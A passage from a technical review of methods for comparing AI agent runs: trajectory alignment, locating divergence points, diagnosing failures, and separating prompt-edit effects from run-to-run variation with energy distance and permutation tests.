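Repeated calls also make the alignment ambiguous. When Zhang and colleagues compared one trajectory from this benchmark with itself, they found 32 equally good pairings, because several calls were identical. The score for consistent order ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the pairing. Pairing identical calls in the order they occur would solve the problem in this case.

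AgentTrails, a system by Wu and colleagues, compares graphs rather than sequences. It first turns each run into a graph that links calls to the data they used and produced. It describes each call by its tool, its inputs and outputs, its surroundings in the graph, and the data it can be traced back to. The similarity of two calls is a weighted sum of their similarities on these features. Calls that are similar enough form a cluster, and each cluster becomes one node in a joined graph, labeled with the runs its calls came from. The comparison doesn't use position directly, so matching calls can still be clustered together when they occur at different points in their runs.

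The two policy reads in the lamp runs would very likely share a node, since they have the same tool, input and output. But the graph might not show the problem. In both runs, the refund takes its order number from the order lookup. If nothing from the policy page appears in the refund's arguments, there may be no link between the policy and the refund in either run, and the joined graph would look the same whether the agent read the policy before or after paying. Anyone checking a rule about which step must come first would still need the timestamps.

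Wu and colleagues describe the system as preliminary. They have not tuned the weights, and there is no established benchmark for checking the links. As a start, they annotated ten runs by hand, marking 234 links between calls and data. They demonstrate the joined graph on three runs of one scientific task. The best-scoring run took a direct path, and the other two made extra calls off that path.

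### TraceProbe: alignment on 2,500 coding runs

The largest of these applications is TraceProbe, the framework that Shu and colleagues built for coding agents. It rewrites each step as one of nine types of action: reading a file, writing a file, searching, running a command, planning, navigating, fetching, starting a sub-agent, or reasoning. Fixed rules then add a label for the effect. Besides "survived", "failed" and "reverted", the labels are:

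- "Justified" marks a read or search of a file relevant to the task, or a command that runs a check. "Off-anchor" marks a successful read or search anywhere else. The relevant files are those that the benchmark's own correct fix changes.
- "Recorded" marks successful actions outside the code, such as updating a plan, and "reasoning" marks steps with no action.

TraceProbe aligns two runs by longest common subsequence (LCS), using one run as the reference. To match, two steps need compatible types, targets and effects, but they don't have to be identical. Successful code changes can match each other, while a failed action can match only another failed action. The matching rule is lenient about off-anchor exploration so that harmless exploration doesn't inflate the differences. Shu and colleagues also built a Needleman–Wunsch version to check whether their results depended on using plain LCS.

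After alignment, the software groups neighbouring actions that have no match, or that match out of order, into divergence spans. With the refunds paired, the lamp runs would have one span before the refund and another after it. TraceProbe sorts the evidence from the spans into three layers. File selection covers whether the run explored or changed different files from the reference. Edit stability covers repeated failures and rewrites, such as overwriting an edit within three steps when the reference did not. Completion behaviour covers dead ends and reaching the same targets in an inefficient order. TraceProbe rates agreement in each layer as strong, moderate or weak, using fixed thresholds. In the figures below, a run counts as diverging in a layer if its rating there is moderate or weak.

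The runs come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, where tests decide whether the agent has resolved the problem. Shu and colleagues ran every task once in each of five settings, for a total of 2,500 runs: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and a third scaffold, OpenCode, with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. All settings received the same task text, so the results compare models and scaffolds, not prompts.

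### Where failed runs departed from successful ones

Shu and colleagues first took tasks that one setting resolved and another did not, and aligned each failed run with the successful run on the same task. The table gives the percentage of failed runs that diverged in each layer. The last column applies only where the software could identify the function that the correct fix changes.

| Settings compared | Tasks | File selection | Edit stability | Completion behaviour | Function selection |
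|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and OpenCode, both Opus | 52 | 38.5 | 15.4 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Codex and OpenCode, both GPT | 101 | 95.0 | 37.6 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| OpenCode with Opus and with GPT | 92 | 71.7 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 17.0 |
| OpenCode with Opus and with GLM | 73 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 20.0 |
| OpenCode with GPT and with GLM | 101 | 79.2 | 43.6 | 51.5 | 19.2 |

Of the three main layers, file selection is the largest or tied for largest in every row, but this does not show that agents fail because they look in the wrong files. According to the paper's abstract, file choice is too coarse to separate success from failure, and the paper's other results support this. In a broader comparison of Codex and OpenCode with GPT-5.4, not restricted to failures, 93.0% of runs diverged in file selection, compared with 95.0% when one of the agents failed. These rates are so close that we can learn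 very little about a failure from the difference in files.

The same check gives a different result for Opus 4.6. The share of runs that diverged in completion behaviour rose from 13.6% in the broader comparison to 38.5% in the comparison with failures, and the share for file selection rose from 18.6% to 38.5%. This calculation is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it shows why a percentage from failed runs should be compared with the same percentage from runs in general before inferring a cause.

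At the finer level of functions, between 17% and 20% of failed runs selected different functions from the successful run in the three rows where only the model changed. Most of the failed runs that the software could check therefore reached the same functions as the successful run and still got the fix wrong. Where failed runs did diverge at this level, the median divergence came around 20 steps before the end. That is a substantial part of a run, since the median run took between 14 and 33 steps, depending on the setting, although failed runs tended to be longer. Someone watching could have noticed the divergence well before the failure, though Shu and colleagues stress that the divergence doesn't prove why the run failed.

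TraceProbe also looks for patterns within single runs, which needs no alignment. The most consistent is the search loop, meaning at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. It occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. But it occurred in 67.6% of runs on the hardest tasks and 34.2% on the easiest, so much of the gap between failed and successful runs may reflect task difficulty. The association with failure held on a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, while the associations for some other patterns reversed. A team comparing two prompts on the same tasks would avoid the problem of differing difficulty and could count how often each version produces search loops.

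### Changing the scaffold, and changing the reference

The broader comparisons use the same model with different scaffolds. The last column shows how often, across 435 tasks, the rating changed when the researchers replaced the fixed Codex reference with each task's shortest successful run.

| Layer | Diverging with GPT-5.4 (%) | Diverging with Opus 4.6 (%) | Rating changed with a new reference (%) |
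|---|---|---|---|
| File selection | 93.0 | 18.6 | 0.69 |
| Edit stability | 31.4 | 13.2 | 22.1 |
| Completion behaviour | 47.0 | 13.6 | 8.7 |

Moving GPT-5.4 from Codex to OpenCode almost always changed which files it worked on, while moving Opus 4.6 from Claude Code to OpenCode usually did not. The two comparisons start from different scaffolds, so they aren't perfectly parallel, but the effect of a scaffold clearly depends on the circumstances. The effect of a prompt edit could also vary between models, so a developer who changes models would be wise to repeat the comparison.

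The last column matters for anyone who plans to compare new runs with one "good" run. Shu and colleagues conclude that file selection is robust to the choice of reference, but that edit stability needs more caution because even successful runs differ in how they rewrite and recover. The caution about edit stability seems right. The 0.69% may be partly an artefact, because the rating has little room to change when nearly every run already diverges from the reference in its choice of files. A check in a setting with less divergence would be more informative.

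Tasks often have several good routes, so the diagnosis of a failed run can depend on which successful run it is compared with. Li, Kuang and colleagues ran a teacher model four times on each training task. Among the airline tasks that it solved at least once, 82.8% had two or more distinct successful trajectories. In a household task, the agent has to put two newspapers on an armchair. It used newspapers 1 and 2 in one successful run, and newspapers 1 and 3 in another. In a failed run, it picked up newspaper 1 and then tried to take newspaper 2 without first putting newspaper 1 down. That missing step is the only error when the failed run is compared with the first success, but a comparison with the second also makes newspaper 2 look like the wrong choice, even though it was a valid one.

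Li, Kuang and colleagues deal with this by pairing each failed run with the successful run it most resembles. That works for diagnosing a failure, but it would bias a comparison of prompts, because choosing the closest match for every new run makes the two versions look more alike than they are. The shop would do better to compare each run of version 2 with several runs of version 1 and report the spread.

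### Similar success rates, different routes

Comparing individual runs can also miss a general change in how an agent works. To detect such changes, Shu and colleagues summarise each setting in a profile, which lists the share of tasks resolved and other figures given as medians per task.

| | Claude Code, Opus | Codex, GPT | OpenCode, GLM | OpenCode, Opus | OpenCode, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
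| Tasks resolved (%) | 77.4 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 64.2 |
| Steps | 27 | 24 | 33 | 17 | 14 |
| Tool calls | 25 | 41 | 33 | 16.5 | 22 |
| Actions that survived (%) | 27.6 | 36.2 | 26.1 | 23.1 | 16.7 |
| Actions that failed (%) | 3.3 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 17.6 |
| Off-anchor actions (%) | 17.6 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 10.2 | 23.0 |

The clearest case is OpenCode with GLM-5 and with Opus 4.6, where the scaffold is the same and the success rates differ by only 0.2 points. GLM-5 took nearly twice as many steps, its actions failed at almost twice the rate, and more of its reading was outside the relevant files. A developer who looked only at the success rate would miss these differences. Claude Code and Codex are also within a point of each other, but both the model and the scaffold differ, so the profile can't show which is responsible.

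A profile like this would be a good first step in comparing prompts. It needs no alignment, so ties and the choice of reference don't affect it. But it wouldn't show the change in the lamp runs, because both have five steps, one refund and one policy read.

### How far TraceProbe's results apply to prompts

The method needs little adaptation for prompts because the alignment does not depend on what differed between the runs. But the percentages may not carry over, since a prompt edit may well cause less divergence than a new scaffold. The thresholds come from SWE-bench Verified, and the check on SWE-bench Pro covered only the patterns within single runs. Both benchmarks consist of Python repair tasks, so an agent that handles refunds would need its own thresholds. Shu and colleagues have not checked their ratings against human judgements.

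The more serious limitation is that the main data contain only one run per task in each setting. Shu and colleagues repeated 50 tasks three times in every setting to see how much measures such as the share of failed actions vary. But the divergence figures come from single pairs of runs, and there is no corresponding figure for two runs in the same setting. If two Codex runs of one task also often choose different files, the scaffold does not account for all of the 93.0%.

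## Where two runs first diverge

An alignment lists every difference between two runs, and long runs may have dozens. A reviewer with limited time usually wants the earliest one that matters, the "divergence point". People use that term in at least four ways, and each identifies a different point in the lamp runs.

| Meaning | How to find it | In the lamp runs |
|---|---|---|
| First difference in wording | Compare the text | Probably step 1 |
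| First different action | Choose a matching rule and align the steps | Step 2, where run A reads the policy and run B looks up the customer |
| First persistent divergence | Also decide what counts as returning to the same course | Step 3, where run B pays the refund before reading the policy |
| First difference that changes the outcome | Change the step and see what happens | None, since both runs have the same outcome |

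### From different words to different outcomes

Because of sampling, the wording of two runs will nearly always differ close to the start, and this first difference means very little. Before the first call, for example, one run might contain "I need the order details" and the other "Let me pull up the order". Wording and actions can also diverge at different points. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, reworded users' requests and found that the first action tended to stay the same while the reasoning drifted from the second step on.

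The first different action is easier to interpret, but it may be as harmless as run B's customer lookup. The refund at step 3 is a better candidate for the persistent divergence, because once the refund is paid, the agent can no longer check the policy first. But both runs end with the same email and the same refund in the database, so a reviewer who checked only the last step might decide that they had converged again. To call a divergence persistent, the shop has to define what the runs would need to agree on again, which here should include the order of the policy check and the payment.

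The last meaning, a difference that changes the outcome, comes from research on failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a paper on systems of several cooperating agents, defines a decisive error as a step in a failed run whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. *CORRECT* (2025) gives an equivalent definition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

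k* = min{ k : R(τ) = 0 and R(τ with step k corrected) = 1 }

Here τ is the run, and R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The definition depends on what the agent would have done after the corrected step, which no log contains. Finding this kind of divergence point therefore requires replaying the run from that step. It usually takes several replays, because the agent samples its later steps too and might succeed in some continuations and fail in others.

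Neither lamp run failed, so neither contains a decisive error. If the policy had excluded order 4417, step 3 might well have been a decisive error, provided the agent would have followed the policy after reading it.

### Sorting divergences into kinds

Once a reviewer knows where two runs part, the next question is what sort of difference it is. The alignment module of shadow_core sorts divergences into three kinds:

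- Structural: a step has no partner, or paired steps differ in their tools, argument names or number of calls.
- Decision: the calls have the same form, but an argument value, the reason for stopping or the substance of the text has changed.
- Style: only the wording has changed.

The module aligns the two runs, then scans from the start and reports the first gap or the first pair with a mismatch score above its noise limit of 0.12, whichever comes first. Differences in text add at most 0.25 to that score, in proportion to how dissimilar the texts are.

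With these numbers, the module can never report a style divergence. If only the text differs, the cost exceeds 0.12 only when the similarity is below 0.52, but the style label requires a similarity of at least 0.90. The module therefore ignores small changes in wording and labels large ones as decision divergences. This is a problem because the similarity measures the overlap between four-character fragments rather than meaning. For example, "Your refund of 40 dollars is approved." and "Your refund of 40 dollars is not approved." have a similarity of about 0.80 and a cost of about 0.05, so the module would ignore the change.

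The lamp runs cause a different problem, because the alignment obscures that the payment now comes before the policy check. Assuming no text accompanies the calls, the alignment with the lowest penalty pairs the steps by position. Its three mismatches add 0.40 each, for a total of 1.20. Pairing the two refunds would bring the total to 1.60, because it leaves one mismatch and two gaps at 0.60 each. The module therefore reports a structural divergence at step 2, with `read_policy` removed and `get_customer` added. A longer list would also include a photo replaced by a refund and a refund replaced by a policy read, but a reviewer would have to combine those two entries to see the change in order.

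The module also gives each divergence a confidence score based on how far its cost exceeds 0.12. All three entries score (0.40 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 0.32. The possible display cut-off of 0.5 in the code's comments would hide all three.

A separate function returns up to five divergences by default, sorted by severity instead of position. It ranks every structural divergence above every decision divergence, so an extra lookup outranks a refund to the wrong customer. The developers reason that a changed sequence of tools is nearly always a real regression, but the shop would again want payments at the top.

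Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, classify divergences by what the agent did instead. They built ten websites that record an agent's exact state, including which information it has seen, and compared successful and failed runs by different web agents on the same tasks. Their divergence point is the last state that both runs share before they part. They distinguish three cases:

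- Wrong branch: the runs take different actions, and neither is the final one, such as placing an order.
- Delayed commit: the successful run takes the final action, and the failed run carries on.
- Premature commit: the failed run takes the final action, and the successful run carries on.

For most of the six agents, the wrong branch usually began when the agent opened the wrong item's page. This finding is more useful to a developer than the label "structural" because it suggests what to fix. Run B's early refund resembles a premature commit, although run B did not fail. The method needs an environment that records exact states, which Chung and colleagues could guarantee only by building the websites themselves.

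### Where repeated runs of one system diverge

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a deployed enterprise search system that answers questions about product documentation. The system decides what to search for, how many searches to make at once and when to stop, then writes an answer. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times, for 7,390 runs, with the same prompt, model, tools, documents and settings, so the study shows how runs diverge without a prompt edit.

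The runs varied a good deal. The system found the correct documentation page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten for only 50.9%.

Ten runs give 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 pairs altogether. A language model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equivalent, and the researchers set the equivalent pairs aside. That left 8,092 pairs, about 24% of the total. They then aligned the two runs in each pair and assigned the pair to the first step at which the runs acted differently. There were five main kinds of divergence:

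- Routing: the runs loaded different tools or document collections.
- Retrieval: the runs differed in the number, type or content of their searches.
- Reasoning: the reasoning text differed substantially before or after a search.
- Depth: one run went through more rounds of searching.
- Generation: the searches were the same, but the answers differed.

Differences in the number of searches are easy to detect, but comparing their content requires a similarity score. Gupta, Bhatia and Li represent each search by its word counts and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts. The score is 1 when the searches use the same words and 0 when they share none. "Broken lamp refund" scores 0.67 against "damaged lamp refund", which shares two of its three words, and 0 against "damaged goods policy".

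If both runs make several searches in a round, the software pairs the most similar searches first and uses the score of the least similar pair. A score below 0.40 counts as a divergence. For reasoning text the threshold is 0.45.

| First divergence | Pairs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 476 | 5.9 |
| Retrieval, all rounds | 3,555 | 43.9 |
| – number of parallel searches, round 1 | 1,623 | 20.1 |
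| – content of searches, round 1 | 439 | 5.4 |
| – number of parallel searches, round 2 | 302 | 3.7 |
| – type of search tool, round 2 | 267 | 3.3 |
| – content of searches, round 2 | 101 | 1.2 |
| – subtle differences in wording | 823 | 10.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,374 | 17.0 |
| Depth | 990 | 12.2 |
| Generation | 1,454 | 18.0 |
| Miscellaneous | 243 | 3.0 |

Retrieval is the largest category, and in nearly half of its cases the runs made a different number of searches in the first round. For a question about admin and usage reporting, for example, one run started with four parallel searches and another with three. This kind of difference was the most common first divergence between runs of an unchanged system, but shadow_core would probably label it structural, which its developers treat as a likely regression.

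The generation category is smaller but includes some of the more worrying cases. In 185 pairs, the runs followed the same route but made contradictory factual claims. In one pair, asked about development sandboxes, one run answered that production sandboxes cannot be reset, and the other that they can be, with caution. Comparing tool calls would not have revealed the contradiction.

The 43.9% for retrieval includes the 823 pairs with subtle differences in wording, where the software found no single step at which the runs clearly diverged. Without them, retrieval accounts for 33.8% of all the pairs. The reasoning category has a similar weakness, because a missing block of reasoning counts as a difference. In one of the paper's examples, in run A the model reasons that the user is asking about dispatcher fields and that it should search the documentation, while run B has no reasoning text.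 The runs may differ more in what the model wrote down than in what it decided.

Gupta, Bhatia and Li acknowledge that the shares may also depend on the thresholds, and that they did not try other values. For instance, a higher threshold for search content would move some pairs from later categories into retrieval.

A more basic limitation is that the study classifies only the pairs whose answers differed. As with the failed runs that Shu and colleagues examined, the shares need to be compared with those for pairs in general. If pairs with equivalent answers also diverged first in the number of searches about a fifth of the time, diverging there would have no apparent connection with whether the answers agreed. The design therefore cannot support the paper's claim that retrieval planning is the main cause of inconsistency. Classifying the other 25,000 or so pairs in the same way would be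 an easy first check. A stronger test, which the paper leaves to future work, would fix the number of searches and see whether the answers became more consistent.

### Asking a language model to find the point

Fixed rules can find the first call that differs between two runs, but they are poor at distinguishing a harmless detour from a change of plan. Several groups instead give both runs to a language model. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for this, with instructions to find the earliest decision point where a successful and a failed agent diverged, state what each did, and give the general rule that explains the difference. The prompt assumes that the earliest difference explains the failure, and it doesn't include an option to answer that it doesn't.

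Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Trail*, are more careful. Their aim is to collect better training data for coding agents, and they wanted to know whether earlier runs reveal decisions worth exploring further. They started with 300 software issues and five runs of the same agent on each. On 51 issues, some runs succeeded and others failed. For each of these issues they selected the most similar pair of one successful and one failed run, using the score:

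s = 0.45 d_full + 0.30 d_25 + 0.15 J_explore + 0.10 J_patch

The two d terms measure how similar the action sequences are, over the whole run and over the first 25 actions. The two J terms measure the overlap in the files the runs explored and modified. Choosing similar runs makes sense because two next actions are comparable only if the agents were in similar situations. The main analysis covers 43 pairs and excludes the other eight, in which the failed run timed out or the collection software failed.

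In the first stage, the model GLM-5.1 received both complete runs and their outcomes. Its task was to find the "earliest outcome-relevant persistent route divergence", ignoring differences in wording, harmless changes of order and equivalent reads. A divergence counted only if it changed something like the working hypothesis, the part of the code under investigation, the meaning of an edit or how the agent tested its work. The model could also answer that there was no meaningful divergence.

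GLM-5.1 located a divergence in 40 of the 43 pairs. It attributed 25 to how the agent implemented the fix, 12 to how the agent checked its work and 3 to the agent's hypothesis about the bug. It rated the divergence as directly relevant to the outcome in 21 pairs, plausibly relevant in 17 and weakly relevant in 2. These ratings are only the model's judgments, and it already had access to the outcomes when it made them.

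The second stage removed much of that hindsight. The model's input included each run up to the divergence and the next action, but not that action's result or which run had succeeded. The model judged whether the two situations were comparable and whether both actions were reasonable given what each agent had seen so far. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the runs reversed the second time.

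The model judged both actions reasonable in both orders for 21 of the 40 pairs, and in only one order for another 10. Li, Yu and colleagues count all 31 as decision points worth comparing. But the verdict changed with the order in the latter 10 pairs and in 6 others, so 21 is a safer figure.

They also repeated the whole audit with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It located a divergence in 41 of the 43 pairs and supported 26 decision points, of which 20 were also among GLM-5.1's 31. The two models gave the same verdict on 60.5% of pairs. With totals of 31 and 26, they would agree on about 55% by chance, so the verdicts on individual pairs are weak evidence.

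The models agreed better on where the runs first diverged. With some of the timed-out runs included, both models found a divergence in 43 pairs, and in 20 of those they chose exactly the same step in both runs.

Even if the second stage were reliable, it would show only that both actions were reasonable. That is enough for a project looking for alternatives to explore, but a team reviewing a prompt edit may care more about cases where one action was unreasonable from the start, such as paying a refund without the required check. The two-stage design would still be useful, because a reviewer who knows that a run failed can find fault with almost any step. In a prompt comparison, the auditor should also not know which prompt version produced which run.

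In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a successful run helps diagnose a failed one. They ran IBM's agent system CUGA on 24 tasks with three different models. On 13 tasks, at least one model succeeded and at least one failed, which gave 26 pairs of one successful and one failed run. For each pair, GPT-4o diagnosed the failure once from the failed run alone and once from both runs.

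The diagnosis from both runs was better than the one from the failed run alone for 12 pairs and about as good for the other 14. One task was to work out how many days remained on a Spotify subscription. When GPT-4o had only the failed run, it concluded that the agent responsible for the final answer had assembled it incorrectly. When it also had the successful run, it identified a rounding error in the code that calculated the days.

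This result is encouraging, but the test was small and Mulian and colleagues judged the diagnoses by hand. A more specific explanation can look better without being correct. The runs also came from different models, so they may differ more obviously than two runs under slightly different prompts.

Reading the failed run alone leaves room for improvement. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes AgentScope, a system that turns a failed run into a graph before looking for the root cause. On one dataset, without access to the correct solution, it named the exact step annotators had chosen in only 25.4% of cases. For one model, many of the wrong answers the researchers reviewed were later steps in the same chain of failure, such as the final check or the submission of the answer. A successful run could help the model avoid this kind of error by giving it something to compare with the steps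 before the failure became visible.

### What a first-divergence report can claim

Finding the first different action does not explain a failure. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined 515 cases in which the same model both succeeded and failed on the same task in three attempts under identical conditions. The first tool call did not predict the outcome, and runs that began with a less common tool choice succeeded 51.3% of the time. Lee also compared the tools in each run with those that most successful runs used. By this comparison, successful and failed runs did not differ significantly halfway through, and did so only at the three-quarter mark. The comparison covers only which tools an agent called, so it would miss an early call with the wrong arguments, but it is still a good reason not to blame the first unusual call.

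Some failures may have no single turning point. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from various steps of its failed runs to measure its remaining chance of success. The chance did not fall at 64 of 95 steps that language models had marked as the first mistake. In 30 of the 47 failed runs, it declined over several steps, none of which accounted for half the loss. The language models had read one failed run at a time. Comparing a failed run with a successful one might work better, but the results would need the same check.

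The cause of a divergence can also come before the divergence. The agent in run B may have decided on a quick refund in its reasoning at step 1, and the customer lookup may have had no effect on that decision.

A first-divergence report is most useful for deciding where to start reading. For the lamp runs, the shop could write: "Run B first differs from run A at step 3, where it pays the refund before reading the policy. This comparison ignores read-only lookups, except those of the policy and the photo." The report should include each run's action at that step and whether the runs later converge. It should not attribute the early payment to the rewritten prompt based on one pair of runs.

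## Separating the effect of a prompt change from run-to-run variation

One run of each version doesn't show how much runs of the same version differ. The shop has to measure this within-version variation before attributing run B's early refund to the rewritten prompt.

Final results also vary between identical runs. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compares system prompts tailored to a profession with a baseline, in three runs on the same 280 text questions. The tailored prompts' lead over the baseline was 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 percentage points. Someone who had stopped after the first run might well have adopted the tailored prompts.

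Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, simulated the common practice of running two versions of a skill once each on a small set of tasks and keeping the edited version if it solves more of them. On three benchmarks, this rule accepted an unchanged skill 24%, 41% and 39% of the time. When the edited version also had to solve more tasks in a second comparison, these rates fell to about 6%, 17% and 15%.

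### How much identical runs differ

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact and sending a message, producing 1,140 trajectories. The system prompt stayed the same, and the tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models.

One of Yagubyan's measures, tool-sequence similarity (TSS), uses the edit distance between two lists of tool names and ignores arguments. For N runs of a task, where s_j is the list of tools in run j:

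TSS = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ_{j<k} [1 − edit(s_j, s_k) / max(|s_j|, |s_k|)]

This score is the average similarity over all pairs of runs, and it equals 1 if every run calls the same tools in the same order. The two lamp runs would score 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

Argument consistency (AC) compares what the agent passed to the tools. Let f_j(i) be the set of argument names, with their values, at step i of run j. Then:

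AC = average of |f_j(i) ∩ f_k(i)| / |f_j(i) ∪ f_k(i)|

The average covers every pair of runs and every step number that both runs reach. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different body text share two of four distinct items, so they score 0.5.

Mean TSS was 0.87 and mean AC was 0.69. The models usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments. Part of the gap arises because AC pairs steps by position, so one extra call near the start can reduce the score of every later step to zero but counts as only one edit in TSS. Yagubyan acknowledges that AC mixes differences in tool order with differences in arguments.

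Sequence similarity also predicted whether the agent got the task right. When a model's TSS on a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when TSS was lower. AC did not correlate significantly with correctness (r = 0.12), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

That conclusion is too broad for an agent that handles money. Yagubyan's scoring required certain tools, so a run that skipped one lowered the similarity and also counted as wrong. The scoring checked only key arguments, often against loose patterns, so it allowed most differences in wording. A different search phrase may well be harmless, but refunding 45 dollars instead of 40 is not. The correlation was also measured across models and tasks. Weak models and unclear requests could easily cause both inconsistency and errors, so a prompt that makes an agent more consistent won't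 necessarily make it more accurate.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences occurred in steps 1 and 2, and suggested monitoring only the first two calls. But the runs averaged 1.9 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones. If first divergences were spread evenly across a run of three calls, two thirds would occur in the first two steps. The 60% figure therefore gives little reason to expect early divergence in a run of thirty calls.

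Bjarnason and colleagues found in 60,000 trajectories that the wording of longer runs diverges early. They tested twelve configurations, combining three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each one ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks resolved differed between the best and worst of the ten runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One configuration with the model Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero.

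They also found the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For the model DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, the median was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, both within about the first 1% of the trajectory. In a pair of Qwen3-32B runs on a Django task, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then the reasoning continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched one file and ended with a broken fix, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

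Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as a small difference cascading into opposite outcomes. That may be what happened, but one pair of runs can't show it, because the agent made many more choices after token 94. They measured the first difference in wording but not how often such a difference leads to a different action.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to avoid run-to-run variation, because it can change the agent's ability. DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. The shop should test its prompts at the temperature it will use with customers.

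Some agents vary less than this. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three model services on short tool-calling tasks at temperature zero. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of results ever changed when they repeated a run, probably because short tasks have few steps over which small differences can grow. Recent models can also be steady on longer tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 of them every time and six of them never, so only two tasks had mixed results. These figures measure variation in scores, not in the steps the agents took.

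Chen and colleagues found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning made scores vary 11 to 58 times as much as they did between identical runs. Almost any edit might therefore change an agent's behaviour a little. To control for this, the shop could write a version 1b that gives the same instructions as version 1 in different words. If version 2 changes the agent's behaviour no more than version 1b does, the new instruction about speed may have had no effect beyond that of rewording.

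### Comparing distances between versions with distances within them

Suppose the shop runs each version four times on the lamp task and computes a distance for every pair of runs, such as the edit distance divided by the length of the longer run. Eight runs make 28 pairs. Six pairs are both version 1, six are both version 2, and 16 contain one run of each. Let W₁ and W₂ be the average distances within the versions and B the average distance between them. If W₁ and W₂ are both 0.20 and B is 0.55, then:

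E = 2B − W₁ − W₂ = 2 × 0.55 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.70

If the edit had no effect, two runs of different versions would be about as far apart as two runs of the same version, and E would be close to zero. Statisticians call E the energy distance. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) uses a form of it to test whether a group of agents' responses changed between two dates.

The within-version distances matter as much as the distance between versions. If runs of version 2 differed from each other by 0.60 on average, the same B of 0.55 would give an E of only 0.30. The shop should report all three averages, because an edit can make an agent less predictable without changing its usual route, and that alone may justify rejecting the edit.

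The distance between trajectories should reflect both the types of steps and their order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats these as two separate kinds of consistency.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compares run-to-run variation with differences between agents, rather than between prompts. The researchers summarised sets of 25 trajectories by how often each type of behaviour occurred. Two sets from the same agent had median distances of 0.060 to 0.069, while sets from different agents were 0.149 to 0.244 apart, so the agents clearly differed by more than their run-to-run variation. TraceProbe's comparison of scaffolds lacks a baseline for run-to-run variation.

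Sometimes runs of the same set-up vary more than the set-ups differ from each other. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the results on flights the agents had not seen. They ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, slightly more than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one appeared better 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that distinguishing the combinations reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

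Repeating only the old version takes fewer runs than repeating both. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times and judged many of its changes from a single run, using the baseline's standard deviation as the noise level. This assumes that the change doesn't affect how much runs vary, which the paper checked by repeating some of the changed set-ups. A standard deviation from three runs is also imprecise. For normally distributed scores, its 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate.

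### The permutation test

With only eight runs, an E as large as 0.70 might be luck. A permutation test measures how often luck would produce a value that high. If the edit had no effect, the labels "version 1" and "version 2" are arbitrary, and any other division of the eight runs into two groups of four was equally likely. The shop can compute E for every division and see where the real division ranks.

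There are 70 ways to choose four runs out of eight. Swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change E, so 35 distinct splits remain. For simplicity, suppose any two runs from the same version are 0.20 apart and any two runs from different versions are 0.55 apart. Then E takes only three values.

| Runs exchanged between the real groups | Number of splits | E |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.70 |
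| One from each | 16 | 0.09 |
| Two from each | 18 | −0.12 |

In the middle row, for example, each group contains three runs of one version and one of the other. The average distance within each group rises to 0.375, the average between the groups falls to about 0.419, and E is 2 × 0.419 − 0.375 − 0.375, or about 0.09.

Only the real split reaches 0.70, so the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.029. That is the probability of getting an E at least this large if the edit had no effect. Four runs per version can't give a smaller p-value on one task. With three runs per version there are only ten distinct splits, so p can't be lower than 0.1, even if the two versions have nothing in common. Shuffling at random thousands of times doesn't help, because there are still only ten splits to draw from.

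The test makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it requires the runs to be interchangeable if the edit had no effect. They aren't interchangeable if the shop runs version 1 on Monday and version 2 on Thursday, and the provider updates the model in between. When Zhou and colleagues reran an unchanged skill on an updated release of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the share of tasks solved was 5.8 percentage points lower than the average of three earlier runs. If the skill had also been edited between the old and new runs, someone comparing them could have mistaken the drop for an effect of the edit. Alternating single runs of the two versions spreads the effect of such model changes across both.

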